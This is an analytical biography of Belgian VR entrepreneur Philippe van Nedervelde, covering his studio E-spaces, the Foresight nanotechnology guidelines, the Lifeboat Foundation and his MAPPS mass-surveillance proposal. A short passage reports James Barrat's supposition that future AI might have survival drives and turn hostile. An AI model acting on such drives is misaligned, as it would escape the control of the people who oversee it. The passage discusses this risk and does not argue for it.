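# Philippe van Nedervelde: Career, Futurist Organisations and Views on Existential Risk

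## Education, military training and virtual reality companies

Philippe van Nedervelde (born 1967) is a Belgian virtual reality entrepreneur and public speaker. He makes his living from three-dimensional online worlds, mostly through E-spaces, a studio he founded. His name comes up in discussions of existential risk because he represented the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, in Europe and became international spokesperson of the Lifeboat Foundation, which works against threats to human survival.

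An existential risk could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Van Nedervelde came to the subject through molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build materials and machines by placing atoms and molecules precisely, possibly with machines that copy themselves. He treats it as one part of NBIC convergence, the idea that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science speed each other up. He is also a transhumanist, someone who favours using technology to extend human life and abilities. Many transhumanists expect a singularity, a period of very rapid change driven by machine intelligence beyond the human level. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it in about 2045.

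Most published information about van Nedervelde's life comes from biographies on the websites of organisations he worked with. One of the fullest is the Lifeboat Foundation's *Philippe van Nedervelde, M.A. Comm., FLF*, an undated page from 2004 or later ("FLF" stands for Fellow of the Lifeboat Foundation). The guest biography at Coast to Coast AM, an American radio programme, matches the Foundation's paragraphs on his nanotechnology work and army training almost word for word, so the two are effectively one source and their agreement proves little. The user-edited encyclopedia entry about him has a banner warning of multiple issues, and its editors have removed claims made in an earlier version. Some points have independent evidence, mainly from a company registry, a European Commission database, film listings and a couple of technology news reports.

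### Degrees and reserve service

Van Nedervelde has a master's degree in communication and a postgraduate degree in media and information science, both from the Catholic University of Leuven, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. He also trained as an officer in the Belgian Army reserve, where he completed a special course on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the defences against them. The Foundation doesn't give the year, his unit or the length of the course. It presents the training as the background to his worry about weapons that new technologies might make possible. This is plausible, but an officers' course in protective measures does not amount to expertise in weapons research.

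The earlier version of his encyclopedia entry credited him with an article in the magazine *Astronomy* at seventeen and cited the May 1986 issue. But someone born in 1967 would have been eighteen or nineteen by then. He may have written the article a year or two before it appeared, or the age, issue or birth year may be wrong.

### E-spaces and the early 3D internet

E-spaces began with what van Nedervelde called "tele-virtuality", virtual reality that several people share over a network. Damer (1996), co-director of the Contact Consortium, a group that studied virtual worlds, dated the arrival of the public version to April 1995. That month, the Virtual Reality Modeling Language (VRML) came out as a commercial standard, and Worlds Incorporated, a small San Francisco company, launched WorldsChat, where any internet user could move through a 3D space as an avatar, or digital body. VRML was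 a file format for describing a scene, which the visitor's computer downloaded and drew itself, so the visitor could walk around freely. In a shared world, a server also relayed each visitor's position and typed words to everyone else.

In October 1995, six months after WorldsChat, the studio launched Milena, a text-chat environment of four 3D spaces modelled on Madrid nightlife. A second version, for the electronic art festival Art Futura, had a virtual gallery where visitors could comment on the paintings. E-spaces counts Milena among the first 3D chat environments on the internet, which fits Damer's chronology, but concedes that it was "neither complete nor robust". The studio dates an earlier prototype, CyberTown, to mid-1993. It was a 3D interface to online shopping made for Ericsson Business Networks in Stockholm. A book chapter by de Mesa (2009), *The Emergence and Characteristics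 of Virtual Worlds*, cites the studio's own web pages for both projects, so it shows outside interest but does not independently confirm the dates.

E-spaces' current home page, *Virtual Reality Studio*, describes the company as the world's oldest continuously operated VR studio, "since 1993", but the studio is the only source for the claim to be the oldest. ECOOM's *E-SPACES N.V.*, a registry entry from a Flemish centre that keeps records on research organisations, says the company was established on 28 June 1996. The two dates could both be right if van Nedervelde and his colleagues worked together for three years before they incorporated. CyberTown, two training simulators from 1994 and Milena all fall within those years.

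E-spaces had to design its online work for slow connections. For a Korean internet community, it limited each virtual venue, including a bar, to 100 kilobytes and the plaza connecting them to 150. A venue took around fifteen seconds to download over the fastest telephone modems of the day. The studio could build more elaborate environments when bandwidth did not matter. For an exhibition in Ghent in April 1999, twelve artists and modellers spent six weeks digitally recreating the historic centres of six Flemish cities from more than 2,000 digital photographs. Visitors used a joystick to move through them in front of three large screens.

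### The client list against the portfolio

The Lifeboat Foundation credits E-spaces with "well over 50" online VR and 3D graphics projects. The portfolio on the studio's older website has 52 entries. Of these, 49 are listed by customer, with 19 on the E-spaces page that opens with an Israeli game world and 30 on the E-spaces page that ends with UNESCO. The other three, on a third E-spaces page, are demonstrations the studio made for its own marketing (a CD shop, a bank and a lingerie boutique). The latest dated entry is from June 2001, so later work could explain the higher figure. However, the portfolio count is generous, because some entries are ordinary websites and a single commission can fill several lines.

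The Foundation also names seven major customers. Four of them have entries in the portfolio.

| Customer named by the Lifeboat Foundation | Entries in the E-spaces portfolio |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Seven, 1996 to 1998 |
| UNESCO | Five models of heritage sites, 1997 |
| Flemish Government | Two, both May 1999 |
| Ericsson Business Networks | CyberTown, 1993 |
| NASA | None |
| Nokia | None |
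| IBM | None |

The studio's work for the European Commission is the best documented. It built Citizens' Plaza in 1997 and Virtual Europe in 1998, 3D sites where people could look up their rights in the European Union. Virtual Europe worked in eleven languages and let visitors meet as avatars and question experts. In July 1997 the studio also went to Luxembourg to show the Commission three prototypes from the COMPASS project, in which small businesses would choose multimedia material about their region by walking through a model of it. According to E-spaces (2000), few projects in that funding programme had won any money.

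A third Commission project, CAMELOT, ran for 22 months from December 1996, and the EU paid half. E-spaces was to find a cheap way to broadcast a talk show on television and the internet at once. The host and guest would appear as lifelike avatars whose faces moved in real time, while viewers at home chose their own camera angle and voted on how they liked the speakers. The Commission's research database, CORDIS, lists E-Spaces, at an address in the Belgian village of Poederlee, as a participant in a project led by the Madrid firm Eptron Multimedia, alongside Philips Electronics UK and a French company, Sparx. This is almost certainly CAMELOT, because E-spaces names Eptron as CAMELOT's coordinator. CORDIS's *ESPRIT project produces 3D character animation* describes the resulting product, a motion-capture package for animators called Bodytrack Studio, which was due on the market in October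 1998.

UNESCO's five entries are models of the old and new libraries of Alexandria, the theatre of Epidaurus, the Parthenon and the Temple of Peace in Rome, all delivered in February and March 1997. The captions of the last two are swapped. Tandem, a computer maker in Cupertino, California, was the customer for an Antarctica website that people sometimes list as work for UNESCO. Tandem organised a polar expedition in the winter of 1996–97 to mark UNESCO's fiftieth anniversary. E-spaces updated the expedition's website during the journey and built a small 3D world that showed the route from the South Pole to the edge of the continent.

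Other projects in the portfolio that involve well-known companies were also somewhat more modest than the names suggest. E-spaces made the Planet Hollywood piece in September 1996, again for Tandem, which was negotiating with several parties over an online presence for the restaurant chain. The piece was a concept mock-up of a Hollywood-themed chat space, meant to help Tandem persuade the other parties. The 1998 DHL project is a set of panoramic photographs that explain how documents move through the courier's Brussels hub. It is ordinary commercial work and has little to do with shared virtual worlds.

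E-spaces was at times candid about how it won such jobs. While negotiating with the Spanish telephone company Telefónica over a virtual street, the team was so sure of the contract that it started building, but the contract never came. "We lived to regret it, of course," E-spaces wrote, adding that it recovered the loss by reworking the street for Tandem, complete with façades copied from Madrid. Small studios in a young market get by this way, so "client" can mean a company that commissioned work, one that was only pitched to, or one that took a project reworked after another deal failed.

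NASA is the hardest listed client to match to a project. The client list on the studio's current site also includes it but names no project for it. The studio is building a model of the Moon's south polar region from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter data, but anyone may use those data, so using them does not make NASA a customer. NASA may have commissioned work that E-spaces never displayed.

### Oil-well simulators

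The studio's later business is industrial training. An undated brochure, E-spaces' *Interactive 3D Simulators for the Energy Industry*, lists ten simulators of above-ground equipment at oil and gas wells, including the pumping unit, the separator, the storage tank and the "Christmas tree" of valves on top of the well. The simulators are meant to train and certify lease operators, who look after a site from day to day. Trainees can take a machine apart, cut it open to watch the fluids move, run through a start-up or shutdown, and practise handling accidents too dangerous to stage. Some of the models have built-in formulas, so that turning a valve in the gas-metering model, for example, changes the flow accordingly.

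E-spaces' *Key Benefits* adds an eleventh machine, a heater-treater, and says a simulator for surface equipment takes one to three months to build. His encyclopedia entry mentions twelve simulators "for BP and the broader oil and gas industry". The number is about right, but the link to BP is less well supported. The studio's client lists include BP without naming a project, and the brochure names no customer for any of the ten.

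### C-Thru, Panoptic Systems and X3D Technologies

In August 2006 van Nedervelde presented MAPPS, a proposal to replace nuclear deterrence with surveillance of everyone by everyone. At the end of that month the technology press covered a surveillance product that his biographers credit to him. New Atlas' *Panoptic C-Thru 3D Video Surveillance System* (2006) described a plan by a company called Panoptic to let one guard watch an entire airport or casino on a single screen.

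The method combined live video with the kind of building model that E-spaces had been making for years. Cheap cameras with a 360-degree view would cover the site. Software would remove the unchanging background from each picture, leaving only the people and vehicles, and place these moving cut-outs at their true positions inside a transparent 3D outline of the building. The guard could move the view through walls and floors to look at any of them. To save bandwidth, the system would send the cut-outs in sharper detail and at a higher frame rate than their surroundings. Pattern recognition would raise an alarm if it detected loitering, running, stressed shouting, a balaclava or a crowd above a set size, and face recognition would check people against a list.

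The whole system was a proposal. Panoptic acknowledged that other companies had already developed most of the parts, and presented the combination and the compression method as its contribution. Gizmodo's *Panoptic Systems C-Thru 3D Video Surveillance System* reported that nobody had installed it yet and raised the possibility that it was a pipe dream.

Neither report mentions van Nedervelde. His connection with C-Thru rests on the encyclopedia entry, which calls him its "patent-filing inventor" but gives no patent number, country or date. Filing an application also doesn't mean that a patent was granted. His trade and his interest in surveillance make it believable that he invented C-Thru, but neither this nor any position he held at Panoptic Systems is confirmed.

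X3D Technologies is even more obscure. The same entry lists him as co-chief executive of the company, a producer of virtual worlds that the film director Michael Bay supposedly co-founded and co-owned. It cites a profile of van Nedervelde on an E-spaces website but gives no founding date, registration or list of productions. Without a company record or a statement from Bay, the claim is best treated as van Nedervelde's own account.

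### A copy of the Earth

His standing among virtual-world developers is better supported. Visualantics' *Inside The Metaverse*, the producer's page for a 52-minute documentary directed by Steven Dhoedt, credits him alongside Damer, Philip Rosedale, who founded the virtual world Second Life, and Richard Bartle, who co-wrote the first multi-user text game. Flanders Image's *Inside the Metaverse* lists the 2010 film's festival appearances, including the documentary festival in Amsterdam. By 2010 van Nedervelde was also using virtual worlds for his other causes. He had given his July 2008 lecture *Awaken the Universe* inside Second Life on behalf of a transhumanist group.

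His best-known forecast about virtual reality, reportedly made in the documentary, is that within decades it would simulate a copy of the Earth and affect nearly every part of most people's lives. The forecast is hard to assess because only a paraphrase is available, without his wording or a date for the prediction. Google Earth already offered a coarse copy of the planet's surface in 2010, but a copy that people live and work in is a much larger claim. His own studio has so far taken on the smaller task of simulating the Moon.

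## From nanotechnology advocacy to the Lifeboat Foundation

While running E-spaces, van Nedervelde also represented the Foresight Institute in Europe, a post he held from 1997 to 2014. Foresight is an educational nonprofit that started in Palo Alto, California, in 1986 in response to K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, according to its own press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). Drexler had been thinking about molecular nanotechnology since the late 1970s, and Foresight promoted his ideas through a conference series, a newsletter and an annual prize named after the physicist Richard Feynman. It believed the technology was decades from full development, which left time to debate how to handle it.

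The Foresight Institute expected nanotechnology to bring cheap building materials fifty times as strong as titanium for their weight, new kinds of medicine, the opening of space and enough material wealth for everyone on Earth. It also expected new military and environmental dangers. The best known is "grey goo", a runaway population of tiny machines that consume living things to make copies of themselves.

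Van Nedervelde's job was mostly public speaking. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he gave multimedia talks across Europe to academic, business, government and lay audiences, and tried to make the subject clear to people without a technical background. He also dealt with the media, attended European Union events such as parliamentary hearings, and assisted Foresight's American executives when they visited. He speaks five languages fluently, which must have helped. His biography gives no dates or topics for the hearings, so it's hard to tell how often he appeared or whether EU officials acted on what he said.

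### The Foresight Guidelines

His most substantial work for Foresight was on safety rules. On 19–21 February 1999, he and eleven other people met in Monterey, California, to draft what became the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology. The group included Drexler, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, Foresight's president Christine Peterson and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Foresight sponsored the workshop with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small research foundation also based in Palo Alto.

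The group wanted researchers and companies to regulate themselves before governments imposed badly informed rules on them. Its model was the guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued in the 1970s for recombinant DNA (genes spliced together from different sources). Privately funded laboratories kept submitting their experiments for review even though they did not have to follow those guidelines.

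One weakness of the comparison is that nobody could test the Monterey rules, because self-copying nanomachines did not exist in 1999. Many scientists doubted that anyone could make them. Biologists, by contrast, could already splice genes when they agreed on precautions, so they could try the precautions in real experiments and show the public that they worked.

The participants also argued against a ban. A fully effective ban would remove the danger, but one that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. They saw reasonable arguments for and against a treaty and did not endorse one.

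The most important rule concerns replicators, machines that can make copies of themselves. They "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Designers could meet this requirement in several ways:

- **Artificial "vitamins".** The machine needs a fuel or ingredient that doesn't occur in nature. If it escapes, it runs out and stops.
- **Broadcast instructions.** The machine can copy itself only while it receives a signal from outside, so its operators can stop it by switching off the transmitter.
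- **Encrypted blueprints.** A machine that carries its own building plans stores them in a code that a single copying error turns into nonsense. A faulty copy then can't build anything, whereas in living things a small error can survive, spread and become the starting point for evolution.
- **Expiry dates.** The machine's programming shuts it down at a set time.

Replicating systems should also leave an audit trail, so that investigators can trace a machine's origin. The rule against replication in the wild is the firmest of the design rules, while the Guidelines only "discourage" evolution inside a self-copying manufacturing system and mutation outside a sealed laboratory.

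The group relied on incentives to get developers to comply. Companies that certified their compliance might pay less for insurance. Developers would share the manufacturing technology, where possible, only with others who had accepted the Guidelines, but anyone could buy the finished products unless they threatened global security. The limit on sharing would put pressure on a company that needed the technology from someone else, but would do little against a government or company that had developed its own.

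### Participant or co-author?

The Lifeboat Foundation and Coast to Coast AM describe van Nedervelde as a co-author of the Guidelines, but Foresight credits him as one of the twelve workshop participants. The participants agreed on a common draft, so "co-author" is defensible for the 1999 version.

It is an exaggeration when applied to the text that Foresight published. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) gives a detailed history of the revisions. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who hadn't been at Monterey, reviewed the draft critically, and Merkle and Neil Jacobstein, the chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, revised it. Jacobstein later rewrote the whole document as a set of scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate themselves from 0 to 5. He is the only author listed on the 2006 version,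 and he thanked more than a dozen people for comments and edits over the years, but not van Nedervelde.

The group was unsure whether the draft was ready for wide publication when *Wired* magazine ran Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned that self-copying technologies might wipe out humanity. Foresight invited him to a workshop session on the Guidelines the next month, and he suggested requiring developers to take out insurance. Foresight published the first public version on 14 June 2000.

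Much of the support came from people connected to the project. The head of Zyvex, an early nanotechnology company, said funding agencies should make researchers pledge to follow the Guidelines, but two of his senior scientists had helped prepare them. Freitas and Merkle described the Guidelines' origins in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), and Reynolds devoted a section of an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* to them. Merkle also attached them to his testimony to Congress in June 1999. Foresight had hoped that organisations funding nanotechnology would adopt the Guidelines, but Jacobstein admitted that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made acceptance difficult.

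### From accidents to attacks

By 2006 the people around Foresight were less worried about accidents. Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued in 2004 that a nanotechnology factory would not need self-copying machines and could instead use specialised tools fixed in place, as on an assembly line. A machine removed from such a factory would be, in Jacobstein's words, "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

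The Guidelines could restrain careful developers but would do little to stop deliberate misuse. Jacobstein conceded that a determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls, and he thought a skilled group of terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, build replicators that could spread in the wild. Defence might then require constant monitoring and an "immune system" of machines that hunted down hostile ones. Because of his army training, Van Nedervelde was particularly concerned about people who meant harm.

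He may have had a chance to discuss this with American intelligence analysts. The Lifeboat Foundation reports that in January 2004 he took part in the External Working Group on Unconventional Security Threats, a consultation in Washington, D.C. It was organised by the Strategic Assessments Group, a unit of the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence that studied long-term political, economic, military and technological trends and brought in outside experts. He was invited for his knowledge of emerging technologies, including nanotechnology.

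The account comes from his own biography. SourceWatch's *Philippe Van Nedervelde* repeats it, but only by quoting the Lifeboat page. It is believable, since the unit routinely consulted outsiders and nanotechnology was a fashionable worry at the time, but attending one consultation doesn't make someone a CIA adviser. Without a list of participants or a report, nobody can tell what he contributed or whether the analysts used it.

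He also joined a task force set up by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a New York nonprofit that studied the social consequences of molecular manufacturing. The task force was meant to draft policy recommendations, because the centre feared that the technology was advancing faster than political preparation for it. The centre's announcement, published on ScienceBlog as *Kurzweil, Others Form Task Force on Nano's Societal Implications*, lists charter members including Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and David Brin, who wrote *The Transparent Society*. Van Nedervelde isn't listed, but the announcement names only some of the members, and his encyclopedia entry cites the centre's own task force page for his membership.

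### The Lifeboat Foundation

The Lifeboat Foundation took on the problem that the Guidelines had left open. Eric Klien, an American businessman, founded it in 2002 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He had earlier planned an independent floating city in the Caribbean, according to his page in the foundation's *Advisory Board* listing. He also ran a web-hosting company, which he sold in October 2005 to work on Lifeboat full time. This helps explain why the foundation became much more active the following year.

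The Lifeboat Foundation believes that dangerous technologies are usually impossible to slow down, so its *FAQ* proposes developing defences faster. The foundation does support giving up some knowledge. It objected, for example, when the US government put the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus on the internet. If the defences fail, self-sufficient colonies in space would keep humanity going.

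Lifeboat shared both people and concerns with Foresight. It gave its 2006 Guardian Award to Freitas and Joy, who had both helped improve the Guidelines. In *2006 Guardian Award Winners Develop Defenses Against Harmful Nanotechnology and Biotechnology* (2006), Lifeboat credited Freitas with showing that a grey goo attack from a single place could, in the worst case, kill everything on the planet within three hours.

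KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006) reported that Lifeboat launched four programmes on 17 August 2006: BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats. The foundation announced eleven more, including AsteroidShield and AntimatterShield, the latter intended to "prevent antimatter-based annihilation". It also announced badges and bumper stickers promoting Kurzweil for president in 2045.

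BioShield was a proposed 100-billion-dollar effort to develop defences against biological viruses. Space Habitats was the fallback, beginning with a design for a self-sustaining station called Ark I. NanoShield, which was closest to van Nedervelde's work, would be a worldwide network of sensors and defensive machines to detect and destroy harmful nanotechnology. Lifeboat acknowledged that whoever owned the shield could use it to oppress everyone else, and that a software bug or a hacker could turn it into a weapon.

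Van Nedervelde explained the launch by arguing that governments and corporations "only think short term", so an outside organisation had to concentrate on threats to human survival. He was partly right. Kurzweil, who advised the US Army on science, complained that the army understood the danger of engineered viruses but that the country hadn't given the problem the money or priority it needed. But the claim is too sweeping. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's own account of AsteroidShield, Congress asked NASA in 1994 and again in 2005 to catalogue dangerous asteroids, with deadlines many years ahead. The foundation also supports a US government programme to help the former Soviet Union dispose of its weapons.

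### His titles

At the launch van Nedervelde was Lifeboat's Chief Evangelist. Later that year Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* listed him as International Evangelist and Klien as president. By January 2008 he was International Spokesperson, and by July 2013 he was also Director of the Informational Transparency Division. Lifeboat doesn't explain what this division does, but its name fits his interest in open surveillance, which he had put forward in his MAPPS proposal two days after the August launch. A later copy of *Lifeboat Foundation* lists him as one of five directors, with Klien, Carl Martinez, Chris K. Haley and Sergio Tarrero.

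His biography was still on Lifeboat's website in January 2026, listing him as spokesperson and division head. This is weak evidence that he is still active there, because the text is the same one SourceWatch quoted in 2013. It describes him as representing Foresight "since 1997" and doesn't mention that the post ended in 2014. Lifeboat also asks readers in it to help him go full-time as spokesperson, so he was evidently part-time when it was written. Whether he remains on the board is unconfirmed.

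### What Lifeboat achieved

Lifeboat has been most successful at recruiting supporters. Its scientific advisory board had 200 members in September 2006, according to Singularity Blog (2006), and the foundation now counts more than 3,000 people on its various boards, including five Nobel laureates. Two of the laureates, Daniel Kahneman and Clive Granger, have died and are listed on a memorial board. The foundation's programmes also multiplied, reaching 21 within weeks of the launch. One was to store seeds, and another was to preserve human personalities, for instance by uploading them to computers.

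Board membership is little indication of how much work a person does. Sonia Arrison, a writer who sits on the board, described Lifeboat as "basically a Website, that raises money for various things". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson turned down Klien's invitation to join. In *Missing the boat*, he explained that he was sceptical of predictions about specific future technologies, especially those a science fiction writer would come up with, and thought the risk of grey goo was small. He also doubted that anyone could say with confidence which precautions would help against such unlikely events.

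Lifeboat's recorded funding is small compared with the cost of its plans. It raised $72,000 in donations and pledges of Bitcoin, according to *Fast Company*. This isn't its whole income, but BioShield alone would cost more than a million times that amount. In 2007 the foundation absorbed the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, a group that wanted to keep a disaster-proof record of human civilisation on the Moon. It has also published books, including *Visions of the Future*, a collection of stories and essays.

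In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), van Nedervelde acknowledged that the foundation would not be paying for orbiting laser platforms any time soon, but added that "we can do something today". The fund's first goal was to pay for a study by Freitas. Freitas had preliminary evidence that machines might not be able to assemble diamond reliably enough at ordinary temperatures for microscopic replicators to threaten all life. This was a sensible and honest choice, because the study might have shown that one of the foundation's main fears was exaggerated.

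The technology journalist Ashlee Vance doubted how far Lifeboat's projects had got, and the foundation's website gives little reason to disagree. In January 2026 it listed twelve current programmes, including three of the original four (InfoShield was missing). The NanoShield proposal was at version 0.90.2.13, the introduction to AsteroidShield still had the line that the report "will conclude with our solutions", and Ark I was at the design stage. Lifeboat had also warned that advanced nanotechnology could set off a devastating arms race by 2020 or sooner, but 2020 passed without either the technology or the arms race. The foundation's closest answer to such doubts is van Nedervelde's remark about the NanoShield Fund, that Lifeboat never expected to build the large defences itself in the near term but could still pay for research.

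Lifeboat also lost its US tax exemption in 2020, so American donors could no longer deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Gudsy's *Lifeboat Foundation*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits, lists it as exempt again, with a ruling date of August 2024, so it seems to have gone without the exemption for about four years.

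## His account of extinction risk and his surveillance proposal

Van Nedervelde's own contribution to the debate about existential risk is his argument for letting everyone watch everyone else, so that nobody can secretly prepare a catastrophic attack. He made parts of this argument in the MAPPS proposal of August 2006, a Lifeboat programme he wrote with other board members in 2007 or later, a podcast in February 2008, and an interview with the journalist George Dvorsky in November 2013.

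### From ADC to SIMAD

Van Nedervelde's argument starts with Asymmetric Destructive Capability (ADC). He told Dvorsky in Gizmodo's *Yes, One Person Could Actually Destroy the World* that as technology advances "there is ever less needed to destroy ever more". He expected the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) to speed this up, possibly exponentially.

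If the number of people needed for an attack keeps falling, one person will eventually be enough. Van Nedervelde calls that person a SIMAD, short for "Single Individual, MAssively Destructive". The 2008 episode notes for Stephen Euin Cobb's podcast, The Future And You, give his shorthand as "The Unabomber on steroids". The Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, was an American former mathematics professor who killed three people with homemade bombs over 17 years. Van Nedervelde imagined someone with a similar grudge and far better technology, who could destroy a city or even a continent. He feared such people more than al-Qaeda, and told Dvorsky he had lost sleep over them.

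Deterrence would not stop them. It kept the peace between the Cold War powers because each side knew the other would retaliate, but a person who hates humanity and is willing to die has no reason to fear retaliation. Van Nedervelde mostly leaves this step unstated, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom later spelled it out. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues that if a weapon is destructive enough, deterrence fails even when every attacker is certain to get caught, because a few people will use it anyway. Someone therefore has to find these people before they act.

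Others had similar worries much earlier. The EA Forum's entry on Bostrom's hypothesis traces versions of it to a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1995 the American admiral David Jeremiah said he pictured "five smart guys from Somalia" using molecular manufacturing to turn the world upside down.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the trend exists. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs, planes or computers. This is a strong objection to ADC as a description of the past, but a weaker one to a forecast about weapons that don't exist yet, since they can't appear in the data. Van Nedervelde offered no data either. His main example, a nanotechnology attack, involves a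 small team with four engineers, so it supports ADC but not the further claim about a single attacker.

### The four gravest risks

Van Nedervelde told Dvorsky that the most serious human-made risks were an engineered pandemic, a global nuclear war, a superintelligence unfriendly to humans, and nanotechnology weapons.

He considered an engineered pandemic especially dangerous in the relatively short term, because people already knew how to design effective pathogens. He cited the 1918 influenza as a precedent. It killed 50 to 100 million people, or 2.5 to 5% of the world's population. He thought a biological weapon might kill nearly everyone, perhaps everyone. The precedent doesn't support so high a death toll, since a disease that killed everyone would have to be at least twenty times as deadly as the 1918 influenza.

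Nuclear war fits the argument less well, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and making them still takes scarce material and a large industry. It belongs on his list as a danger between states, which is the problem he originally designed MAPPS to solve.

Van Nedervelde expected that a small, determined team could build a nanotechnology weapon of mass destruction by about 2040, give or take ten years. He said that "nukes are small fry" by comparison. According to Gizmodo, Robert Freitas and others had verified the estimate. The estimate depends on anyone being able to buy a molecular factory by then. Nobody has built one, and the early end of his range is only about three years away. Freitas's own doubts about replicators also make the estimate less credible.

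Van Nedervelde said least about AI. The podcast notes list "unfriendly AI" among the risks, and he named superintelligence in 2013, but neither source records an argument from him about how it would arise or why it would be hostile. The AI argument in the interview comes from its other guest, James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*. Barrat thought machines might far surpass human intelligence within a few decades, and might have survival drives like ours or be badly programmed.

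Dvorsky asked Barrat whether one person could build a catastrophic AI. Barrat doubted it, comparing the task to the Manhattan Project, which cost $26 billion in 2013 money. He expected a rich organisation such as Google, IBM or the US National Security Agency to build one before any small group did. On this view, AI was an exception to SIMAD. Barrat wanted an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Until that body existed, a wealthy consortium could hire the best researchers and help them work cautiously, or pay them to stop.

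Neither guest discussed the danger that an AI well short of superintelligence could help someone make a biological weapon. AI developers now guard against this too. Anthropic, for example, has added safeguards against biological misuse to its models. This danger makes AI relevant to SIMAD because a lone attacker doesn't need to build a powerful system if he can misuse someone else's.

### Replacing the bomb with the eye

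MAPPS stands for Multi-laterally Assured Pervasive Permanent Sur-/Sous-veillance. Van Nedervelde chose the name as a reply to MAD, mutually assured destruction. According to P2P Foundation's *MAPPS*, an encyclopedia entry from a group that promotes decentralised cooperation, MAD rests on two sides having a similar ability to destroy each other, whereas MAPPS would give many parties a similar ability to see what the others are doing. The aim is to make it impossible to prepare an attack unnoticed, rather than to threaten punishment after one happens. The entry's link to a promised full white paper is still a placeholder.

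The fullest version of the proposal is the Lifeboat programme *SecurityPreserver*, with which van Nedervelde aimed to detect attacks before anyone could finish designing them. The programme would supplement Lifeboat's planned shields, on the reasoning that each attack stopped early is one fewer that might overwhelm them.

The sensors would be smart dust, a term coined by Kris Pister, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley. Pister's group wanted to fit sensors, a computer, a two-way radio and a power supply into a device the size of a grain of sand. These devices, called motes, would form a mesh network, in which each passes on its neighbours' messages. If a mote fails, the message takes another route. Van Nedervelde expected later motes to be small enough to float in the air and draw power from sunlight. He called the complete system Panoptic Smart Dust Sousveillance.

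Sousveillance means watching from below. Under van Nedervelde's proposal, governments would watch citizens, but citizens would also watch governments, companies and each other. He summed this up as the "4 Es", short for "Everyone has Eyes and Ears Everywhere".

He expected the proposed surveillance to let countries check directly whether a rival was building a nuclear weapon, which might have prevented the mistake about Iraq's arsenal. Citizens could verify that police, judges and ministers obeyed the law, and could see how much a factory polluted. The state would catch tax cheats, and courts would no longer drop cases for lack of evidence. By 2013 he also expected it to end domestic violence and most corruption.

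*SecurityPreserver* concedes that the surveillance would leave people only "the privacy of their own thoughts", that nearly everyone would hate this, and that societies would probably accept it only after everything else had failed. They would do so "kicking and screaming", and only if the surveillance were truly mutual.

By 2013 van Nedervelde described the loss of privacy more mildly. He told Dvorsky that the system would end "absolute privacy" but leave most people with "relative privacy". He found this acceptable because he expected pattern-recognition software to do most of the watching, so that a person would rarely look at anyone's private life. A machine checking for weapons is different from a neighbour watching someone undress, but if the system keeps its recordings, a person can look at them later. Relative privacy therefore depends on rules about storage and access, and he didn't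 propose any.

### Two quintillion motes

Van Nedervelde suggested an average of three motes per cubic yard in the lower atmosphere, each 50 cubic microns or less. Fifty cubic microns is about half the volume of a red blood cell and one twenty-millionth that of the cubic-millimetre motes he described as current in 2013.

He didn't say how high the cloud would reach. If it were one kilometre deep and covered the whole Earth, the sum would be:

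- **Air:** 510 million square kilometres of surface times one kilometre gives about 5.1 × 10^17 cubic metres.
- **Motes:** three per cubic yard is about 3.9 per cubic metre, which gives 2 × 10^18 motes, or two quintillion. They would be some 60 centimetres apart.
- **Material:** at 50 cubic microns each, they would fill only about 100 cubic metres, the volume of a small flat.

The total agrees with the "quintillions of sensors" mentioned in *SecurityPreserver*. An adult would breathe in about 40 motes a day. Raw material would not be an obstacle, though manufacturing the motes might be very difficult.

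Power would be a much bigger problem. A mote that small would catch at most about 14 billionths of a watt in full sunlight, and nothing at night or in a dark basement, where someone might well build a weapon. A single mote also couldn't recognise a face, because at 60 centimetres a lens about four microns wide can't separate details less than roughly 10 centimetres apart. Many motes would have to combine their readings while the wind blew them around, and someone would have to keep replacing those that settled or washed out in the rain.

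The data would be hard to handle too. There would be 250 million motes for every person alive. If each sent one bit per second, the network would have to process 250 megabits per second per person, about as much as ten ultra-high-definition video streams.

*SecurityPreserver* says that people could also evade the dust by filtering the air in a building, destroying the motes over a whole country, or communicating through a direct link between brain and computer, which is harder to monitor than a keyboard. According to the paper, such evasion would be fairly easy to detect, but detection is useless if nobody acts on it. The result could then be "the worst of all worlds", in which ordinary citizens live in full view while a dictatorship works on whatever it likes.

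This is a serious problem for MAPPS as a replacement for nuclear deterrence. If a nuclear-armed state cleared the motes from its territory, other states would have to persuade it to let the motes back in. Their last resort would be to threaten force, which MAPPS was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Screening for the next Unabomber

Van Nedervelde also wanted to find dangerous people while they were young. He proposed "a humanity-wide psychological immune system", in which schools, health services and security agencies would continually look for people whose behaviour was seriously and persistently abnormal. He saw this as a precaution that needn't be draconian.

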